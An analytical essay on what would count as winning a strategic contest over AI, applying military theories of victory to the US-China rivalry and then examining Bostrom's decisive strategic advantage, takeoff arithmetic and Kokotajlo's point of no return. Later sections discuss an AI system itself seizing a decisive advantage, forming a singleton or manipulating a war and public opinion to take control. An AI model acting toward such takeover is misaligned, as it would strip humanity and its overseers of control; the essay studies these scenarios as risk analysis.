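# What Counts as Winning a Strategic Contest over AI

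## What a claim to have won must specify

Governments, companies and political movements compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to put them to use, and to decide what anyone may do with them. Most of the literature concerns the United States and China. Writers often refer to winning, but they disagree about what would count as a win. Some mean a superiority so great that no rival could resist it. Others mean supplying most of the world's users. Still others hold that nobody wins if humans lose control of AI. An actor could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

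A few terms recur throughout. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, an armed force or the world. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are available for anyone to download and run. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ a good deal. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe it as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans, a much more demanding standard.

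Heather West, who leads the geotechnology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Kliment of the news outlet GZERO that the United States is winning the race for the most capable models, China the race for diffusion, and Europe the race to regulate. As she recognized, these claims do not contradict each other. American models score highest on most measures of capability, which West attributes to decades of talent moving to Silicon Valley and to wealthy investors willing to take risks. Chinese models cost less, do most tasks about as well, and come in open-weight form, so foreign customers need not worry about Washington cutting off access. The European Union passed the first comprehensive AI law, and although the law is not yet fully in effect, a company deploying AI in Europe has a clearer idea of its duties than it would in many other places.

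The same fact can support opposite claims about who is winning. A Chinese open-weight model that trails the American frontier by some months is evidence that China is behind in capability. If thousands of firms abroad run it on their own servers because it is cheap and nobody can withdraw it, it is also evidence that China is ahead in diffusion. When Kliment asked West which race she would choose to win, she picked diffusion, saying there is no point in throwing a party nobody comes to. That is an opinion about which race is worth winning, and further measurement of the models would not settle it.

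Analysts disagree even about how many races there are. Kahl and Mitre count five between the United States and China. Four are races to do something first or better: to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to build the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. They do not list regulation as a separate race, but West does, and names Europe the winner.

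### The five parts of a claim

To be checkable, a claim that somebody has won must specify the contestants, the prize, the threshold for winning, how long the result must hold, and who judges it. Changing any one of these can change whether the claim is true.

A claim to have won must specify who the contestants are. An American company could build the best model in the world without the United States having won anything, since the company has its own customers and purposes. The contest may also have more than two sides. West thinks that coalitions of middle powers could compete for parts of the industry, and mentions Canada working with the European Union, and the Gulf states, which have capital and, for now, access to chips. The United States might therefore win against China but not against everyone else.

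The prize is whatever the winner gets, and people often confuse it with the measure they use to track progress towards it. For example, almost everyone who pursues a high score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, wants revenue, military strength or influence over other countries, and takes the score as a sign that these will follow.

The threshold is how much is enough to win. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, gave an unusually definite one, which Kahl and Mitre quote: the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American AI technology, and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology. This improves on most talk of winning because one can imagine it turning out false. But it doesn't cover the wide range of outcomes in between, such as an even split, and "80 percent of the world" could refer to people, countries, spending or the amount of computation, which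 might well give different results.

Duration matters because leads can be temporary. Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, remarks in *Theory of Victory* (2008) that no rational assessor would concede a strategic victory if the winner could sustain it for only weeks or months. The remark was about wars, but it is highly relevant to AI, where West puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at four to eight months.

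A claim to have won must also specify who judges. The contestants may judge for themselves, but each will tend to pick the measure that makes it look best. Customers, allies, voters and later historians may also reach their own verdicts.

An American politician who uses the slogan "win the AI race" has more or less named the contestants, since the audience will understand them to be the United States and China, though "China" could mean the Chinese state or a few Chinese companies. The slogan leaves the other four parts unspecified. The word "race" suggests a threshold that somebody will cross first, but not where it lies. Donald Trump's version, which Kliment quotes, is "Whoever wins AI, wins", which describes the prize only as winning. Two rival governments could each announce on the same day that they had won, and neither could refute the other's claim. This vagueness may be part of the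 slogan's appeal, as people who want quite different things can all support it.

A complete claim might be that American companies will have beaten Chinese ones in the market for AI services when they take more than half of the world's spending on such services in each of ten consecutive years, according to figures from a statistical body that both governments accept. The criterion may be a poor one, but the claim specifies the contestants, the prize, the threshold, the duration and the judge, and evidence could show it to be false.

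### Races, wars and standing rivalries

A race has a finish line set before the start, and the order in which runners cross it decides the result, even if a loser refuses to admit defeat.

In war, by contrast, the enemy has a part in the ending. This follows from the view of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* (1832) remains the starting point for most Western thought on the subject, that war is the use of force to bend an enemy to one's own purposes. The historian Hew Strachan argues in *How do wars end* (2026) that all wars, even those that end in unconditional surrender, close with some negotiation, because the losing side must first accept that more fighting will not get it what it wanted, and the winning side must offer terms that make surrender bearable. An older writer, H. A. Calahan, quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Peacemaking and the perils of victory*,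 held that the victor presses the war, but the vanquished make the peace. Strachan gives the example of 1870, when Prussia destroyed a French army at Sedan and Napoleon III accepted defeat and gave up his throne, but the French fought on without him. The Soviet Union also fought on after losing three million men between June and December 1941, many of them in mass surrenders.

A standing rivalry, such as that between firms in the same market or great powers in peacetime, has no finish line or formal surrender. The rivals' positions change from year to year. The rivalry can stop if one party collapses or loses interest, but it need not end.

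Commentators disagree about which of these the contest over AI resembles. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen doubts that "race" is the right word, since it implies a finish line, a winner and a loser. He quotes the writer Dan Wang, who sees no clear end point or medal for first place and prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which includes spreading AI through society as well as building good models. Roggeveen then considers nuclear weapons. During the Second World War it mattered enormously who got the bomb first, and the war would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had done so. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. The importance of getting a technology first can therefore depend on the kind of contest the countries are in. On Roggeveen's view, calling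 AI a race makes sense if AI will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms and if the two countries are already in a struggle for survival, neither of which is obvious.

To show that an actor is ahead, one needs a measure and a date. To show that it has won, one also needs a reason to think the contest is over: the actor has crossed an agreed line, the opponent has given up, or the opponent can no longer catch up. In a standing rivalry, an actor can only be ahead, unless the parties set a threshold and a period themselves, as companies do when they aim to lead a market for a decade. Many writers on AI show that one country is ahead and then write as though they had shown that it has won.

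### How military strategists define victory

Strategists have long argued over the meaning of victory, and their distinctions are more careful than anything in the debate on AI. Applying them to AI takes some care, however. Strachan insists that war is unlike economic competition because it involves people killing each other, which changes the relations between them. A company that loses a market, for example, does not surrender. He also argues that people who cannot tell war from peace will not know how to end a war. The debate on AI can therefore borrow mainly a set of questions from the strategists.

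Clausewitz judged victory first by its purpose. War continues policy by other means, so a victory that does nothing for the policy is worth little, and a belligerent must stop once its effort exceeds the value of its political object. His account of victory, which Bartholomees quotes, has three elements: the enemy loses more material strength, loses morale, and openly admits both by giving up his intentions. Clausewitz also held that an attacker usually weakens as it advances, because it leaves garrisons behind and its supply lines grow longer. At some point, which he called the culminating point, it has just enough strength to hold what it has taken. An attacker that pushes further risks a counterattack in which it may lose more than the whole advance gained, so the time of its furthest advance is a bad time to measure its success.

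Bartholomees treats victory as an assessment, somebody's opinion, rather than a fact or condition. Casualties and captured territory matter because they affect that opinion. The results for the two sides are therefore partly independent. In the war of October 1973, Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal and stood up to Israel. By the end, Israel had cut off one of the two attacking Egyptian armies and could have destroyed it. Yet President Anwar Sadat could tell Egyptians with some plausibility that they had won, and Bartholomees thinks this enabled him to make peace. When the parties want different things, one can win without the other losing, which is also why West's three simultaneous winners are possible. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point applies this reasoning to Ukraine, where Moscow's idea of victory may differ fundamentally from Kyiv's or the West's.

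Success also comes in degrees. Bartholomees rates overall success on a scale, and separately rates achievement (how well an actor carried out its strategy) and decisiveness (how the war affected the political issues behind it).

| Scale | Lowest | | | Middle | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Defeat | Lose | Not win | Tie | Not lose | Win | Victory |
| Decisiveness | Exacerbated | Significant deterioration | Potential deterioration | Status quo | Potential solution | Partial solution | Resolution |
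| Achievement | None | Negligible | Slight | Limited | Measurable | Significant | Total |

Bartholomees treats winning and victory as different degrees of success. A side wins if it succeeds on the battlefield and achieves some of its political goals. Victory is nearly total, probably final, and resolves the dispute. Strategic victory must also last and be acknowledged by the opponent. His cautionary example is the First World War, which looked like an Allied victory in 1918 but which most people now regard as a military success that left the underlying problems unsolved or made them worse.

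Bartholomees says that everyone gets an opinion on who won, and that for Americans the opinions that matter are, in order, those of the American people, political and military elites, allies, and everybody else. Judgments of victory are usually less subjective than this may suggest. According to American Foreign Relations, when the historian Melvin Small and the political scientist J. David Singer compiled statistics of wars since 1816, they assigned victory or defeat in all but one of fifty interstate wars and forty-three others that they classed as "extra-systemic". So most wars seem to have a winner that scholars can accept, though a list of victors does not show whether winning settled anything.

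Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who advised both governments, defended the idea of decisive victory against those who thought modern war no longer decided anything. A decisive victory settles the question at issue, so that the loser cannot or will not reopen it. In *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory*, Gray (2002) adds two other ideas, strategic success and strategic advantage. Strategic success, in the ordinary sense of the words, means achieving the political aims one had on entering the contest, whether or not the opponent is beaten. Strategic advantage is a lesser result, a better position from which to carry on. Gray advises against treating decisive victory as all or nothing, since success or advantage may serve policy well enough. He also doubted that technology, including the precision weapons and information systems that many of his contemporaries were calling a revolution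 in military affairs, could guarantee any of the three.

In *Why Policymakers Are Confused About Victory*, William Martel, who taught security studies at Tufts University, distinguishes tactical, strategic and grand strategic victory and divides the strategic kind further. He counts the American Revolution as an existential strategic victory, Korea as a limited one and Vietnam as a limited strategic defeat. He considers the Second World War a grand strategic victory because it transformed international politics. The Cold War was another, although he calls it "fortuitous" because nobody had expected the outcome. He would describe any victory by how far it changes the status quo, how much of its resources the state must mobilise, and what obligations the winner takes on afterwards. Discussions of winning rarely mention these obligations, but in Martel's reading of American history, they tend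 to be heavier at higher levels of victory.

Martel gives policymakers the main responsibility for defining victory, and Bartholomees gives the public the verdict. These views are compatible because they concern different moments. Leaders can and should say in advance what they are trying to achieve, and Martel thinks democracies lose public support when their leaders fail to. But leaders cannot control how others judge the result.

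Fred Iklé, an American scholar who served in Ronald Reagan's Defense Department, wrote *Every War Must End* (1971) about how governments get out of wars. He complained that historians and strategists had given this subject much less thought than how wars begin. Much of the book concerns the quarrels inside governments over whether to stop, which matter most when a government is losing. In an Arms Control Wonk piece also titled *Every War Must End* (2013), Michael Krepon takes the book's central lesson to be that leaders who choose war owe their country a strategy for ending it on good terms. Krepon quotes a preface in which Iklé warned against sending troops merely to demonstrate resolve, because a demonstration will not make a determined adversary withdraw. Iklé also warned there against a strategy of punishment by bombing targets whose loss does not help to defeat the enemy's forces. Both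 warnings concern what would make the other side stop. Bryen (2019), in *There is No New Thing Under the Sun*, adds that a state should have achievable aims and should stop when it has met them.

### The Tet offensive, 1968

At the end of January 1968, during the lunar new year holiday of Tet, North Vietnamese troops and southern Viet Cong insurgents attacked cities and bases all over South Vietnam. They hoped to set off a general uprising, but none came. The offensive was a clear tactical defeat. The attackers suffered very heavy losses, and American and South Vietnamese forces drove them out of most places within days, though the battle for the city of Hue lasted weeks.

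American officials had spent the previous autumn telling the public that the war was going well, but an enemy that could strike everywhere at once did not look close to collapse. On 31 March President Lyndon Johnson cut back the bombing of North Vietnam, offered talks, and announced that he would not seek another term.

Clausewitz offers a way to see how both things could be true. He wrote that an opponent's power of resistance is the product of the total means at his disposal and the strength of his will, which Bartholomees sets out as a formula:

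R = M × W

Because a side's power to continue a war is the product of its means and its will, a large fall in either greatly reduces that power. The Tet Offensive used up a good part of the attackers' means in the South. It did very little damage to American means but weakened American will a good deal, so American power to continue the war shrank even though the army was intact.

Tet probably hastened a change that the war's toll had already prepared, rather than turning the war by itself. Gideon Rose's *How Wars End*, a Council on Foreign Relations history of how American wars have ended, describes officials who kept raising the scale of the effort, hoping to persuade the enemy to desist, until the public grew impatient. By 1968, on his account, finding a way out had become as important as avoiding a loss. Hanoi did not gain in the way it had planned, since the uprising failed and the offensive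 had its effect in Washington. On Bartholomees's scales, North Vietnam's achievement in the field was slight, and the offensive's decisiveness was at most a "potential solution". The United States did not agree to withdraw until five years later, and South Vietnam fell two years after that.

Years later Colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese officer that the United States had won all the battles. As Bartholomees tells it, the officer replied that this might be so but was also irrelevant. Each man was right by his own criterion, but the war's outcome depended on the officer's.

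### The Gulf War, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991 and on 24 February launched a ground war that lasted about a hundred hours. US Central Command estimated soon afterwards that Iraq had lost some 3,800 tanks and the United States fifteen. The coalition achieved its aim of expelling Iraq from Kuwait. Krepon regards the war as one of the very few since 1945 that the United States has ended victoriously and decisively, and thinks that George H. W. Bush's administration had learned Iklé's lessons.

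Rose judges the same war less favorably. Washington's chief aim was to free Kuwait, but it also wanted to remove the threat Iraq posed to the region without garrisoning Kuwait indefinitely or governing Iraq. It convinced itself that one of Saddam Hussein's own subordinates would get rid of him after such a humiliating defeat, but none did. Shiites in the south and Kurds in the north rose against the regime, and Hussein crushed them with his remaining forces, including helicopter gunships that the ceasefire terms allowed him to keep flying. A decade of containment followed. War Room's *Aftermath the First Gulf War*, a discussion from the US Army War College, links the regime's survival to years of disputes over sanctions and then to the invasion of 2003.

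Hussein claimed to have won. Bartholomees takes the claim seriously because the regime's strategic objective, once the coalition had intervened, was to survive, and it did. Survival is a very small prize, and the case shows how a contestant can claim victory by lowering the threshold for winning after the fighting starts.

Krepon and Rose hardly differ about the facts. The coalition won completely if the prize was Kuwait, and that result has lasted and nearly everybody accepts it. If the prize was a Gulf region safe from Iraq, the coalition had little more than a strategic advantage in March 1991, and twelve years later the United States went to war again over what remained unsettled. Martel's own verdict changed. The first edition of his book, in 2007, had a category called political-military victory, which HistoryNet explains as achieving political ends by force without completely defeating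 and conquering the enemy, and it classed the Gulf War as a decisive case. By 2011 he was calling it a limited strategic victory. He also counts it among the wars that re-established the precedent that victors take on long obligations.

### Theories of victory

The phrase "theory of victory" has two uses. Bartholomees and Martel want a general theory of what victory is in any war. The narrower use, now more common, is an account of how certain actions will lead to the desired end in a particular contest, despite what a particular enemy does. Bartholomees mentions that Bradford Lee of the US Naval War College used the phrase in this sense. Gray had used it in the title of a 1979 article, which argued that American nuclear planning needed a theory of victory. The Strategy Bridge's *The Importance of the Strategic Level* includes the idea in its description of strategy, as the means by which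 a state obtains success from war.

People easily mistake a goal or a plan for an explanation of how a side will win. A goal is a state of affairs that somebody wants, and a plan is a set of actions with people and resources assigned to them. Neither includes a reason to believe that the actions will achieve the goal. That reasoning is nearly always weakest on what the opponent will do in the meantime.

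In the Gulf War, the goal, the plan and the theory of victory were distinct. Washington's wider goal was a region free of the Iraqi threat. Its plan for the air and ground campaigns worked, but its theory of victory, that a beaten Hussein would fall to a coup, was false. In Vietnam, the theory was that a gradually increasing effort would convince Hanoi to give up. James Micciche, a US Army strategist, judges more harshly that there was hardly a theory at all. In his account, the Pentagon turned a policy of attrition into essentially tactical tasks, such as killing more enemy troops and bombing certain targets. American forces carried out these tasks and collected a great deal of data on them, against an opponent who was fighting without limits. Strategists sometimes keep the same theory through many plans. The Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet held in the 1920s that bombing cities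 would break a people's morale and so end a war. Air forces have acted on this idea many times since, and Bartholomees observes that it has yet to work unambiguously.

The same check applies to AI. Kahl and Mitre recommend that Washington enforce its controls on chip exports, secure its laboratories against espionage, and see that American companies have the computing power, data, people and energy they need. These measures are a plan for reaching a goal, which is to stay at the frontier. To connect them to victory, one must also explain why being first would leave the other side unable to catch up, unwilling to try, or worse off even if it does. Kahl and Mitre doubt that being first will do this on its own. They argue that as frontier models become easier for everyone to obtain, the first mover's advantage may not be decisive, and the result will depend on who uses the technology most effectively.

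## Winning as a decisive strategic advantage

The best-known argument that being first could settle the contest is in chapter 5 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in virtually every field. He asks whether one project to build such a system might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. A project has what he calls a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

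DSA is an appealing criterion of victory because it gives the contest an end. Once an actor has the advantage and uses it, nobody else can reopen the contest, which is the most complete form of Gray's decisive victory. Clausewitz required the loser to admit defeat, but that is unnecessary here because the loser's consent no longer matters.

People who want the United States to race for such an advantage usually call it something else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, claims in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give a "decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority". Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. The phrases are arguably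 weaker than his term. The United States had robust military superiority over Iraq in 1991 but could not bring about the regime change it hoped for.

### From a lead to domination

*Superintelligence 7* (2014), which Grace wrote for an online reading group, summarizes the argument that a leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. At first, people do most of the work of improving an AI system, and the leading project relies heavily on discoveries made elsewhere. Past a threshold that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of that work itself. Progress then speeds up, because a more capable system is better at making improvements. Rivals that have not reached the crossover continue at roughly the old pace and fall further behind. Once the gap is large enough, the leading project can prevent the others from building or using anything that could challenge it.

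The result would be a singleton, which Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not conquer anyone in the usual sense. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a large enough lead could stop others from catching up in the technologies that matter for its security, and might leave them alone in most other respects. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

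A singleton can also come about without a winner. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world in which everyone followed the same self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he did not assume it would be a good one. A singleton could end arms races, but if it went bad, there would be no other states to overtake it, intervene, or take in its emigrants.

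### The lead and the transition

The argument depends on how the length of the lead compares with the length of the takeoff, a project's transition from the threshold to overwhelming capability. According to Grace, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next in the historical cases that Bostrom considers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is four months and that overwhelming capability means 64 times the capability at the threshold, or six doublings. If the transition takes two months, a leader that crosses the threshold on 1 January finishes on 1 March, while the follower crosses it on 1 May. The leader can use the two months between to make sure the follower's takeoff never begins.

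If the transition takes 24 months, the follower crosses the threshold when the leader has 20 months left. Both then improve quickly, and the gap between them depends on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. With a doubling every four months, the leader is always one doubling ahead. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the first takes about a year and the last less than two weeks, so the leader makes more than half of its doublings in the final four months.

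| Transition | Growth | Follower's position when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | A doubling every ten days | Two months short of the threshold | More than 64 to 1 |
| 24 months | A doubling every four months | 20 months into its own transition | 2 to 1 |
| 24 months | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | 20 months into its own transition | About 11 to 1 |

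The last row corresponds to Bostrom's point that a second project may start its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence. A slow transition therefore makes a DSA less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nobody knows what ratio of capability would be enough to dominate the world, or what units to measure capability in.

The table also assumes that the two projects learn nothing from each other, which is much more plausible over two months than over 24. Bostrom thought even a rival that closely monitored the leader might need months to change its approach. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another replied that the government might take a while to realize it was losing, and that the code might suit different hardware.

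The two-month case has become harder to defend. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that when the idea took shape, many people expected AI to consist of explicitly written programs, which would need no lengthy training and might rewrite themselves within hours or weeks. Today's large language models take a long time to train. According to the essay, a takeoff based on them would probably last months to years, and several projects might take off at once.

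### Kokotajlo's argument from history

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responds to people who thought Bostrom's argument failed without a sudden jump. He tries to show that a slow transition could be enough. By a soft takeoff he means roughly something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

He thinks that for much of history, a state with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could not have taken over the world. During and after the Industrial Revolution it probably could have, because technology changed so much more in thirty years. He conjectures that the lead an actor needs, in calendar time, shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 10 to 100, the required lead falls from thirty years to between three years and about four months. Leads of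 that length are fairly common in technology today, so one may well exist in AI when the takeoff starts.

The leader must also keep its lead for the several years the takeoff lasts. Kokotajlo originally thought this quite likely. The leader could keep its discoveries secret, lobby for rules that slow its competitors, and attract the best staff and the most investment. During the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, spies and imitators had decades to steal from a whole economy.

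He later decided that this step was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field makes 100 discoveries a year, so a three-year lead is 300 discoveries and a thirty-year lead is 3,000. If the pace then rises tenfold, 3,000 discoveries amount to a three-year lead, which by his conjecture is enough for a DSA. But a project that started with a lead of 300 discoveries is now less than four months ahead. To regain a three-year lead, it must make and keep secret another 2,700 discoveries that its rivals lack, which is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

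Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks a great deal. The wind represents public research, from which a project might take 90 percent of its new ideas.

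The correction weakens the case for a DSA most when many organizations share in the progress. Kokotajlo still thinks that an organization doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a DSA. He also accepts a reader's suggestion that research may speed up more than spying and leaking do, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Both claims seem reasonable, but they are guesses about conditions nobody has observed. The historical premise is also a guess, because no industrial state was ever thirty years ahead of all the others at once.

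### Holding the advantage and using it

By Bostrom's definition, an actor can have a DSA and never use it. It might be too cautious or scrupulous, or it might try and fail through bad luck. In Gray's terms, unused superiority is a strategic advantage, however large, and an actor has to use it to achieve a decisive victory. A country that had a six-month opportunity to dominate the world and let it pass would have had a DSA, but it would be odd to say that it had won.

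*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower definition, under which an actor has a DSA if it has both the ability and a plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop. The same weapon can therefore give a DSA to one actor and not to another. An engineered disease that would kill 99 percent of humanity might give one to a terrorist group, but not to a democracy, which would never release it. The drawback is that judging whether a country has a DSA now requires predicting what its leaders would be willing to do. It seems clearer to assess an actor's ability first and its willingness separately.

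Whether the owner of the advantage must use violence depends partly on whether they can reveal it. The essay points out that a government can threaten others with a weapon they know about, and they may give in before it is used. A weapon that works only while secret, such as a drone swarm that an AI company has hidden from its own government, is worthless unless used. Owners are also tempted to act when their advantage will soon expire. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb in the years when only one country had it.

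The definition doesn't specify how long the advantage must last, but the leader's superiority only has to last long enough for the leader to make it permanent. If the leader in the two-month example can disable every rival project by 1 May, a lead of four months is enough, and it no longer matters how fast the follower would have been. The resulting domination must last much longer. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones, and that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. That is speculative, but such stability would easily meet Bartholomees's requirement that a strategic victory last longer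 than a few weeks or months.

An AI system could cause a catastrophe as bad as any other without dominating the world, for example by destroying human civilization and itself in the same attack. Some writers on AI risk therefore use a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. This threshold suits the study of catastrophes better than the study of victory, because a state that destroyed its rivals and itself would have denied them their goals without reaching any of its own.

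A state that wants to win and survive must overcome the threat of retaliation. The same essay on pathways to a DSA argues that the advantage must defeat at least one of the conditions for nuclear deterrence: the victim's leaders are able and willing to order a second strike, their weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage would matter to the attacker. An actor that cannot defeat any of these conditions may be far more powerful than its rivals and still be unable to dominate them.

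### Whether a particular state could gain it

Discussions of a race for decisive strategic advantage (DSA) tend to combine several claims that Mateusz separates. The weakest is that some AI technology could, in principle, give a present-day superpower a DSA. A stronger claim is that the United States can build this technology under present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment. A third is that American domination would be good, and a fourth is that racing for it is the best American policy, given how China and others would react. A person can accept the first claim and reject the rest. Advocates of racing typically argue for the last and assume the others.

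Mateusz accepts that the technology may be possible but doubts that the United States can count on it, because far stronger countries have often failed to impose their will. The United States was by any measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in his view it failed in all three. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently driven off nearly everyone who tried to make contact. The technological gap there is far larger than any between great powers, yet outsiders still haven't been able to change how the islanders live without doing more moral harm than they would accept.

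These cases support a narrower conclusion than Mateusz draws, which is that a state with scruples needs much more superiority than a state without them. Nobody has much to gain from subduing North Sentinel, as he partly concedes. In the three wars, the stronger side limited the force it used and eventually lost the will to continue, as the United States did after Tet. Bostrom's definition doesn't require scruples, so a ruthless actor would meet it sooner.

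A state could also finish well ahead without gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In Mateusz's examples, the United States would be sure of winning a war against China and its partners but only with heavy losses, or could bargain from strength but not dictate terms. He finds that most advocates of racing say little about what the leader should do in that position. If neither side gains a DSA, both might end up worse off, in a standoff like the Cold War's but with more dangerous weapons. He adds that an AI system might be able to destabilize or even take over civilization, yet be useless for reliably shifting the balance between states in one side's favor.

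RAND, an American research organization, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the economic version of this claim, in which feedback makes an early lead grow until the follower cannot restore the balance.

### The point of no return

If a contest can end in a DSA, it may be over well before anyone takes control. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, made this argument about the risk that AI systems themselves seize power. He wrote that the day that matters for planning is when the people working to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which he called the point of no return.

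He gives three examples of how the outcome might be settled early, before the AI holds any political power. Researchers might have a superhuman system safely confined but not know how to make it share human aims, while others are about to build and release their own. Less capable systems might have become so profitable that no government could slow them down. AI persuasion tools might have divided the public so badly that nobody could get the danger taken seriously.

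The usual statistics might not show the change. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a later post in which he develops the idea, argues that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before the world economy starts to grow noticeably faster. He does not consider the argument conclusive, and he expects influence over the future to be lost gradually rather than on a single day.

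The same reasoning applies to a contest between states. In the two-month example, the follower may have lost on 1 January, when the leader crossed the threshold, if it could no longer stop the leader by then. The leader doesn't have overwhelming capability until 1 March, and the follower may not realize what has happened until its own project fails in May, or later. The leader might not know in January either, since it can't be certain that its system will keep improving. Unlike victory in Bartholomees's sense, which is somebody's opinion, a DSA is a fact about what the contestants can do, and it could exist for months before anybody recognized it.

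### When the AI system is the winner

Bostrom's argument applies equally if the actor with the advantage is an AI system pursuing its own aims rather than a government or company. He thinks such a system would be more likely than a human group to use a DSA to form a singleton. Part of his reason, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports, is that people are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. A government offered equal odds of ruling the world and of being destroyed would almost certainly refuse. An AI system that gave equal weight to doubling its resources and losing them would have no such reason to refuse. A human group must also keep its members loyal to the plan, which a single AI system might not have to do.

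Such a takeover might look like a war between human factions rather than one between humans and machines. In the comments on Grace's summary, one reader cited the conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred Spaniards as examples of a DSA. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system would have local help too. It might advise one side in something like a world war, and somehow be in charge when the fighting ended.

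In that case the state that built the system first would still have lost the contest. Grace adds a qualification that applies to both machines and companies. All the copies of an AI system might together be more capable than all of humanity, yet the system might have no DSA because its copies belong to different owners and work for different purposes. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way. Capability gives a strategic advantage only if a person or machine can direct it as a unit.

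### Objections and replies

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote a dissent that Grace published with her summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because it is worth more when more people use it. If the group keeps the technology to itself, the rest of the world still does more research in total and overtakes the group. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

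A reader of the dissent replied that the team need not outproduce the whole world. It might need to overpower only the main armies, or it could steal what it did not make. Christiano answered that a rich and productive firm is more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with robbing everyone else. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent of them.

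Christiano's figure also depends on the size of the contestant. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump, and leading AI companies now spend far more than his imaginary team. He has since agreed that a major power could plausibly pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Much of his objection is therefore about who could gain a DSA, and it applies less to the United States or China than to a small laboratory.

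Dan Wang's doubts, which the Lowy Institute quotes at length, concern the United States and China. He argues that Chinese AI companies are behind the American ones, but not by years, so they would probably achieve superintelligence soon after an American company did. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, he sees no reason to expect an American monopoly to last, any more than it did with the bomb. This is the 24-month case. A defender of the decisive-advantage view can reply that whether four months is a short lag depends on how fast the leader is moving at the time. Wang allows for this by making an exception for an advantage that is immediately decisive. He and Bostrom disagree about how quickly superiority would arrive and how soon the leader could use it, and the current gap between American and Chinese models cannot settle either question.

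Aschenbrenner's defense is that superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years, so that even a short lead would put one side far ahead in technology. His example is the Gulf War, where a technological lead of twenty or thirty years decided the fighting, but the opponent was a single middling power without nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo's correction applies here too, because a one-year lead amounts to decades of technology only if the leader is still a year ahead after everyone has sped up.

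Wang's other complaint, that the race has no finish line, does not apply to Bostrom's definition, which puts the finish at the point where no rival or coalition could prevent the leader from taking control. But nobody can say where that point lies. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists reasons why it may be further off than enthusiasts suppose, including that new weapons need energy and physical experiments as well as intelligence, and that rivals who believed the leading project was close might attack it first. A government that adopts this criterion therefore commits itself to a race of unknown length, and might not notice if it or a rival crossed the line.

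## Winning as a lasting lead in the most capable AI

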